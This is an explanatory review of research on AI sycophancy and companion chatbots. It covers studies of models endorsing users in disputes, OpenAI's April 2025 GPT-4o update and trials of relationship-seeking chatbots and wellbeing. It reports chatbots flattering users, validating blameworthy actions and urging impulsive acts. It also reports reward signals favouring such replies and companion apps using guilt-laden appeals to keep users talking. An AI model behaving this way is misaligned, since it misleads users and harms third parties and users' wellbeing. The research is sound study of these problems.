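In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, adding news stories to people's feeds reduced polarisation slightly but gave users a worse experience. By contrast, when a chatbot sides with its user in a quarrel, the user can like it more but become less willing to make peace with the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive approval of the user's actions, outlook or self-image. Earlier research had mostly looked at agreement with factual claims, such as whether a chatbot agrees that Nice is the capital of France. A chatbot can show social sycophancy even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

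### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

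For the first and third sets, GPT-4o judged whether each reply explicitly approved of the user's action, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The researchers then calculated the action endorsement rate:

$$\text{action endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{approving replies}}{\text{approving replies} + \text{disapproving replies}}$$

On requests for advice, the approval rate was 39% for human replies and about 87% for the average model. The paper's headline figure, that models approve "49% more often", is a gap of 49 percentage points, as Lee (2026) points out in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, though it sounds like a rise from 39% to 58%. On the harmful statements, the models' average approval rate was 47%.

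The formula leaves out replies that took no explicit stance, so only about 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted for a typical model. If a model approves in 26 replies out of 100, disapproves in 4 and does neither in 70, its rate is 26/30, or 87%, although it explicitly approved in only 26% of its replies. Cheng and colleagues left out the other replies because human checkers could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. When they counted the replies in other ways, the models still approved far more often than people did.

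For the Reddit posts, the models had to give only a verdict. The researchers chose only posts whose top comment blamed the poster, and the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of them. The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

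The 51% figure is limited evidence of flattery, because choosing between the two verdicts at random would have cleared 50% of the posters. It does show that the models often failed to recognise what Reddit users saw as wrongdoing. That standard is also open to dispute, since Reddit users who vote on strangers' quarrels are not representative of people in general. The result held when the researchers used the judgements of paid online workers instead, but the norms were still largely American.

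### Experiments with imagined and real quarrels

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance, which made it harder to pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either a favourable reply like GPT-4o's or one rewritten to say they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

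| Agreeing chatbot compared with disapproving one | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The percentages compare average answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. In the imagined disputes, participants' belief that they were right rose from roughly 3.3 to 5.3, which moved the average answer from "I was wrong" to "I was right". The effect was half as large for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour. It fell by 1.45 points in the imagined disputes and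 0.49 in the real ones.

The published version adds a third experiment, in which 801 people read the same kind of replies, but half believed a person had written theirs. People thought less of a reply when they believed it came from AI, but it influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to that judgement, so making a chatbot sound colder would not solve the problem.

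None of the experiments included an even-handed adviser. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral group was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the critical chatbot disapproved whatever the user had done, and some of the gap in willingness to apologise may have come from guilt it caused. The 10% is therefore the difference between two extremes, and a switch from flattery to fair advice would probably have a smaller effect. The ratings also compare only these extremes. Users rated a chatbot instructed to condemn them only 9% lower than one instructed to approve, which suggests that many people will tolerate criticism.

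The experiments also measured what people intended to do, but someone who feels defiant after a chat may still apologise the next morning. The closest measure of behaviour came from messages that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. But they never sent these messages, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which social sycophancy made users' real-life interactions seem worse to them over time. This is closer to the outcome that matters, but it is also self-reported.

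### The person who never rates the reply

Part of the loss falls on the other person in the dispute. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a dispute before writing to the other person, and the 25-point difference in apologies holds for letters they actually send. With the agreeing chatbot, 250 more recipients would get a letter with no apology or admission of fault than with the disapproving one. Any ratings the company collected would come from the letter writers, not the recipients, and would tend to be higher for the agreeing chatbot.

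The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view, which may be how they reduced the wish to apologise. A friend who knows both people might explain the other person's side, but a chatbot usually has only the user's account.

Sometimes the user is in the right. No outsider judged the real conflicts in the live experiment, and a woman who has stopped lending money to a cousin who never pays it back may owe him nothing. A chatbot that always disapproved would harm her. But the agreeing chatbot would also have backed the cousin if he had asked, so its support gave her no information about who was right.

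Reassurance can help people too. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) observes that politeness and empathy can look identical to sycophancy. Telling a nurse that a patient's death was not her fault is kind and true if nobody could have prevented it, but dangerous if she misread the dose and will do so again. The paper concludes that better detection software cannot settle such cases, because people first have to decide what counts as support and what counts as sycophancy.

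### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, before Cheng and colleagues posted their preprint. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

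OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user writes at midnight that she wants to email her boss to resign and tell him what she thinks of him. The scores and weights below are invented.

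| Reply | Main signal | Predicted thumbs-up | Score with main signal only | Score with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests sleeping on it | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.80** | 0.68 |
| Cheers her on | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

The main signal still scores the cautious reply higher, but with that signal weighted at 0.6, the encouraging reply has the higher combined score. Training would then make the encouraging reply more likely, even though nobody at the company had asked for reckless replies.

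OpenAI's standard behaviour tests looked good before the launch. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their metrics, so OpenAI was partly testing the update against the signal it had just added to the training. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

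OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help users who may later regret acting on a chatbot's agreement, such as by sending an email at midnight, but it would not help other people who are harmed, such as someone who never gets an apology from a satisfied user.

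This is the company's own early diagnosis. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is uncertain.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the first two authors work. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values. A language model assessed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 so no researcher had to read them.

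Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted moral judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the combined rate of moderate and severe cases across all three categories was about 8%. Sycophantic agreement was the most common route to false beliefs, which were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. It also wrote messages to relatives and former partners that some users sent and regretted.

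The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Share of thumbs-up, compared with all rated conversations | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Higher | Higher |
| Distorted moral judgements | Higher | Lower |
| Distorted actions | Higher | Lower |

The lower ratings in the last column result partly from how the researchers identified these cases, which was often by the user's regret. It is more informative that people who had apparently taken on a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still gave high ratings. Asking users about an item some days later, as Forethought proposes, would probably detect the regretted message to an ex, but it would not detect a man's mistaken belief that his colleagues are spying on him if he still holds it.

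These comparisons do not show that disempowerment caused the higher ratings. People choose which conversations to rate, and someone in distress may be grateful for a long, patient exchange whatever advice it contains. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. For each prompt, they generated 32 replies and selected the one the preference model scored highest. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. The model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why it did not favour such replies, as the raters apparently did, though it did not reliably select against them either.

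### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do better on some tests of sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 4 to 5.2 for two versions of GPT-5 (lower is better). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies that discourage or moralise.

Results for quarrels are less encouraging. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The American companies had all released stronger models by the end of that year. One test gives a model the same dispute twice, told once by each party, and measures how often the model clears both. This avoids relying on Reddit to decide who was right. Two coin tosses would clear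 both parties 25% of the time. DeepSeek cleared both in 43% of disputes through its consumer app and in 82.3% through its API, the direct connection meant for software developers.

That gap is a reason for caution about sycophancy scores in general, because researchers mostly test models through the API while the public uses the apps. DeepSeek's result on this test was an exception to the general pattern across the four models, in which the apps were more sycophantic than the APIs, for example in validating users whom Reddit had blamed. The both-sides test also has a weakness, because some quarrels are nobody's fault and a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score.

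*SyPS* (2026) finds that sycophancy changes with cues in the user's message, such as confidence or distress, so tests with neutral prompts may understate it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November report by UNESCO and University College London in which all 15 models tested gave up a significant share of their correct answers about climate when challenged. The report does not give results for each model.

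Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tried to make models consider the other party during training. In their method, a model lists the people whom a piece of advice could affect, writes several possible replies, and judges whether each person, including the user, would find each reply acceptable. They then train the model to prefer replies that everyone would accept. In tests on small open models, this cut the share of blameworthy Reddit posters whom the model cleared of blame from 75.0% to 34.1%. The share of disputes in which it cleared both parties fell from 62.9% to 26.6%, which is still about what coin tosses would produce.

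The vetoes come from the model's guesses about other people, which are based only on the user's account. If a man leaves out that he read his sister's diary before she shouted at him, the simulated sister cannot object to it.

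## A month with chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated a chatbot straight after a single reply or conversation, so their answers cannot show whether people keep liking a chatbot that flatters them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute. In two trials with 3,534 British adults, they varied how strongly a chatbot was tuned to befriend its user and measured how much people enjoyed it, whether they missed it and how their health changed.

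### Liking and wanting

Psychologists call the pleasure of an experience "liking" and the drive to have it again "wanting". The two usually go together, since people return to a café they enjoy. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge review their theory that addiction can separate them. They argue that the brain's dopamine systems produce wanting but not liking. Repeated drug use can make these systems oversensitive in vulnerable people, who then want the drug more without enjoying it more. Drugs that block dopamine receptors, by contrast, reduced how much people wanted food, cocaine or heroin but not how much they enjoyed them, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. The same paper describes such separation as an exception, often due to interference with the dopamine system.

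Return visits and time spent are more direct measures of how much people want to use a product than of how much they enjoy it. If people return to a chatbot more often while enjoying it less, the company's retention figures will still improve. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a warning sign of dependence, but not proof of it. A runner may enjoy her tenth training run less than her first and still be keener to go, because the race is now a week away.

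### Setting the dose

The researchers could have instructed a chatbot in words to be friendly, but a participant can override such an instruction by asking it to stop. They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add to the model's own:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

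Here $h$ is the model's list of numbers at one stage of its processing, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. To find $v$, the team collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one distant. They trained $v$ so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

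The relationship-seeking replies used humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and expressions of commitment to the user. Suppose a woman mentions that a job interview went badly. At −1 the chatbot might list ways to prepare for the next one. At 0.5 it might sympathise, make a joke and ask how she is feeling tonight. At 1 it might describe its own worst interview and say it had been worrying about her all day.

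Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effects of steering vary between prompts and are unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore tested their vector on 297 people before the trials. Each increase in dose made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking by roughly the same amount, without significantly reducing the coherence of its replies.

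In the main trial, 2,028 adults chosen to match the census talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. This gave 20 groups of about 100 people. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

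The main results compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones, so they show the difference between a friendly chatbot and a deliberately distant one. The difference between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one is probably smaller.

### Ratings over twenty conversations

Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it once a week, all on scales from 0 to 100.

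| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |

These are averages over the month. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per conversation, and ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19. The lead at conversation $s$ was therefore roughly

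$$\text{lead}(s) = 11 - 0.36\,(s-1)$$

Kirk and colleagues attribute the fall to habituation, the fading of a response with repetition. But habituation to friendliness is only part of the explanation, because slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the distant chatbots.

A developer who collects ratings after one conversation would record the 11-point lead and miss the decline. Suppose the distant chatbot is 6 points better at explaining things clearly, and users care equally about clarity and engagingness. The friendly chatbot would then lead by 5 points overall after one conversation but trail by 2 by the twentieth. Training on such early ratings would favour the friendly version, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why current models are so sociable. The early ratings did give the right order on engagingness itself, since the friendly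 chatbots were still ahead at the end. If their lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about the 32nd conversation, but it might well level off first.

People found a dose of 0.5 most appealing and liked the full dose less. Too much emotion and claims of personal experience may put people off, much as a robot that looks almost human can. The researchers tested only two positive doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. They also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Scores rose by nearly one point a year, and the median model of 2025 matched a dose of 0.28. Over that period, models were therefore moving towards the level that people found most appealing.

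Emotional topics were also more engaging than political ones at first, by 2.6 points in the first conversation. Over the whole month, though, they had no significant advantage, and people rated them 4.3 points less helpful. Memory made little difference to any of the ratings, perhaps partly because relationship-seeking chatbots seemed to remember people even when they had no memory of earlier conversations.

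### Missing the chatbot

The researchers' main measure of attachment was separation distress, or how sad people said they felt that their conversations had finished for the week. It rose by about 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster at higher doses, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues pointed out that excitement also fades in healthy friendships and marriages while attachment grows. They were more concerned that people felt less understood by the chatbot even as they became sadder to leave it.

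Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. By then, "finished this week" meant finished for good, so the rise may partly reflect a change in what the question meant. The 6-point difference between friendly and distant chatbots is better evidence, because both groups were about to lose their chatbot.

The researchers also asked people before and after the month how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised this reported likelihood by about 6 points more than distant ones, and emotional topics raised it by about 7 points more than political ones. In the single-conversation trial, neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect a month later.

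One measure recorded behaviour rather than self-reports. After the final survey, the researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the single-conversation trial. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and some people may have said goodbye out of curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the most distant chatbot, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards.

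Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed over time, using separation distress as the measure of wanting. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking chatbots caused this pattern in one extra person in 20, or one extra person in 12 when they compared friendly chatbots on emotional topics with distant ones on politics. But the classification depends only on the direction of each change, so it would include someone whose liking slipped from 70 to 69 while their separation distress rose from 20 to 21. Since separation distress rose on average in every group, a chatbot that people like less as its novelty fades will put more people in this category, even if few of them have a problem.

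The summary of Gausen's talk on this research, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), refers to "addiction-like patterns", but the paper is more cautious. It notes that a higher dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the most relationship-seeking chatbot produced less attachment than the moderate one. Questionnaires are also an imperfect test of the theory, because wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense can be unconscious (*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*).

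Psychologists also set a higher standard for attachment and addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which found that none of the evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world and is upset by separation. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other parts of life or carrying on despite harm. Loss of control is hard to detect in a trial where researchers decide when people chat. Addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use.

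The bonds can still matter to users. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users of real companion apps grieve when an update changes the companion's personality.

### Health after four weeks

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into a score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with distant chatbots, relationship-seeking ones changed emotional health by −0.02 SD (95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by +0.05 SD (from −0.04 to 0.13). Relationship-seeking chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by about 3 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

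People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse than those who discussed politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one conversation. The emotional group was no worse off, whereas the political group was better off by 0.09 SD (0.16 SD in the first version of the paper). They concluded that the emotional group had probably missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.

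That conclusion depends on comparing two trials, and nobody randomly assigned people to one or the other. It is also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. Perhaps any short daily task helps people a little, and dwelling on problems in the emotional conversations cancelled out that benefit, which would mean those conversations did some harm. People who have spent a month discussing their health, careers and relationships may also be more likely to report problems in a questionnaire. The chatbot was not trained as a therapist, so the result does not apply to systems designed for treatment.

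The main trial found no health benefit, but everyone in it talked to a chatbot. If talking to any chatbot helps lonely people, the friendly and distant groups would both improve, and the difference between them could still be zero. The intervals are also too wide to rule out small effects. At this precision, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11 SD, so it could easily have missed one of 0.06 SD, the size of the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook.

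An average can also hide harm to a few people. At the start, 4% of the participants used AI for companionship or emotional support every day. If the friendly chatbots had lowered these people's emotional health by half an SD and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 SD. A trial of the general public will include few people like the simulated users in *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to extremely dependent users who have withdrawn from human contact.

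Participants spent 100 to 200 minutes with the chatbot in total, which someone who uses a companion app for two hours every evening would reach within two days. So little use leaves plenty of time for friends, and losing time with friends could take much longer than a month to affect health. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship to less human contact and lower wellbeing.

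All the results also come from one model, much smaller than the leading systems of the time. A more capable chatbot might give better support or remain appealing for longer. The researchers paid people to come back, whereas in ordinary life some would have stopped when the novelty wore off and others might have talked for hours. The trial therefore cannot show whether people would choose to keep using a chatbot they enjoyed less, or whether a company offering the more distant version would keep its customers.

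### Trials in 2026

A later experiment did find a negative social effect that did not show up in wellbeing scores. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. As in the British trial, emotional wellbeing did not differ between the versions. But users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 1–7 scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before.

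Satisfaction probably fell because users compared the people in their lives with the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by those people than by the chatbot, but for users of the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13. The sycophantic chatbot had come closer to matching their friends, while they had not come to feel significantly less understood by other people. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

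Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over time, whereas Kirk and colleagues found a decline. People may tire of displays of friendliness sooner than they tire of agreement, but this is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and questions. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose situations where users were considering something unwise, which is when flattery is most likely to matter.

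In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They had exchanged only three rounds of messages with each, so this early preference might weaken with use. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This adds to the suspicion that the disapproving chatbot caused some of the difference in willingness to apologise that Cheng and colleagues attributed to agreeable chatbots.

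A month of daily use might make people want more of almost anything. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the study. The trial had only 183 participants, too few to settle the question, but it suggests that researchers should compare a companion with another pleasant daily activity before they attribute people's wish to continue to the relationship.

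## Companion users followed for a year, and trials against human contact

A month is probably too short for a chatbot to take the place of friends. Researchers at Stanford and other universities looked for signs of chatbots replacing friends among people who had chosen their own companions on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to personas such as fictional characters, romantic partners and mentors. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. The team's follow-up that September, *Living with AI Companions*, covers 1,182 users, 439 of whom answered a second survey about 12 months after the first.

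### Measuring more than mood

Both studies measured wellbeing with six questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2014. The full inventory has 54 questions and also covers topics such as learning, autonomy and purpose. Three of the six questions are about whether people are satisfied with their lives and whether they feel good or bad most of the time. The other three are about whether they feel lonely, whether they belong in their community, and whether anyone gives them support. People answer on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers reverse the answers on loneliness and bad feelings, then average all six, so a higher score means better wellbeing.

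Suppose a man enjoys his evenings with a chatbot but knows nobody who would drive him to hospital. He might score 6 on each of the three questions about feelings, and 3, 2 and 1 on the three about other people. He would average 6 on a mood questionnaire, but 4 across all six questions. A woman with close friends who is going through a depression could also average 4, so analysing the two halves separately would help distinguish the two cases.

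In the first study, 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those whose main reason was companionship scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than other users (about a third of a standard deviation). Companionship was also associated with lower wellbeing when the researchers identified it from users' descriptions or chat histories.

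In the survey data, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. Among those who came mainly for companionship, however, the published coefficients imply almost no link between intensity of use and wellbeing (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Companionship users who were more willing to confide in the chatbot had lower wellbeing, but this may be because unhappy people have more to confide. Of the conversations in which users disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

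### Less time with other people

The follow-up tested whether people who keep using a companion see less of others and feel worse as a result. The researchers measured engagement by how intensively people used chatbots, whether they described the chatbots as companions, and how readily they confided in them. They also asked how much time people spent each day in person with friends, family, classmates, colleagues and others.

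People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and were also more likely to have turned to them for companionship. The table shows how engagement at follow-up was related to the other answers, in standard deviations.

| Engagement at follow-up | Link with in-person time | Link with wellbeing through in-person time | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
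| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The third column comes from multiplying two steps. People whose use was one SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others, and each SD of in-person time went with about 0.14 SD of wellbeing:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.024$$

Given how widely the answers varied, this is equivalent to one person in five lowering one of their six answers by a single point.

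According to the paper's abstract, the lower wellbeing is mainly due to reduced in-person contact. But the links in the last column, although not statistically significant, are more than twice as large as those through contact. By these estimates, contact explains only about 30% of the total.

The results do not establish cause. The researchers asked about in-person time only at follow-up, in the same survey as later chatbot use and wellbeing, so nobody knows whether heavy users had seen more of other people a year earlier. A woman who lost her job during the year might stop seeing her colleagues, feel worse and have more time to talk to a chatbot. Her answers would fit the proposed explanation even if the chatbot had no effect on her. The analysis adjusted for earlier wellbeing, age, gender and relationship status, but not for events like job loss. Half the wellbeing questions also concern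 social life, so people with little company may score lower even if their mood is no worse.

The researchers tried to address the timing by simulating chatbot use at points between the two surveys. The link with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use came closer to the first survey. This could mean that recent chatbot use affects wellbeing, or that people turn to chatbots when they are unhappy.

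About 63% of the original users did not return, mostly because they had left the site where the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively. The researchers corrected for the dropout statistically but acknowledge that some bias may remain.

Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four English-speaking countries four times in a year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Lonely people seemed to seek companionship from chatbots, and this may in turn have made them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Repeated surveys can help show which change came first, but something else in people's lives could still cause both, so Folk cautioned 404 Media against calling the result a "spiral".

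*Living with AI Companions* points out that if chatbots replace human company, users' friends lose some company too, but the study surveyed only the users.

### Trials with a human alternative

Short experiments have found more favourable results. Julian De Freitas summarises several in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger, apparently mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief continued but did not build up.

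In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner. How they felt afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, but not on whether they believed the partner was a person or a chatbot.

In a longer trial, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen and validate their feelings like a caring friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Everyone completed a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15.

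UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person said they felt less lonely. Texting the chatbot Sam did no more for loneliness than writing in a journal. Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal, so a mood survey after each chat would have made the chatbot look useful. Gizmodo reports that students exchanged about eight to ten messages a day whether they texted a person or Sam, so the number of messages does not explain the difference in loneliness.

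De Freitas objects that the students with human partners had met them briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The trial also had only about 100 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 SD from the chatbot.

Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can support someone else. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when talking to a person. A conversation between two students can also help both of them, whereas a conversation with Sam can help only one person.

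Companion apps can act as if they need the user's support. De Freitas cites an audit of five major platforms, all of which used emotional appeals when people tried to leave, such as the companion complaining of neglect. In an experiment, these appeals kept people talking for longer, so they raise engagement without giving the user another person to help.

After Li and colleagues' trial ended, students with human partners were the most likely to keep up their daily task, followed by those with the chatbot. Their behaviour was consistent with the results of the loneliness questionnaire. A company that only compares versions of its own chatbot would not find out that its users would have been better off texting a classmate.

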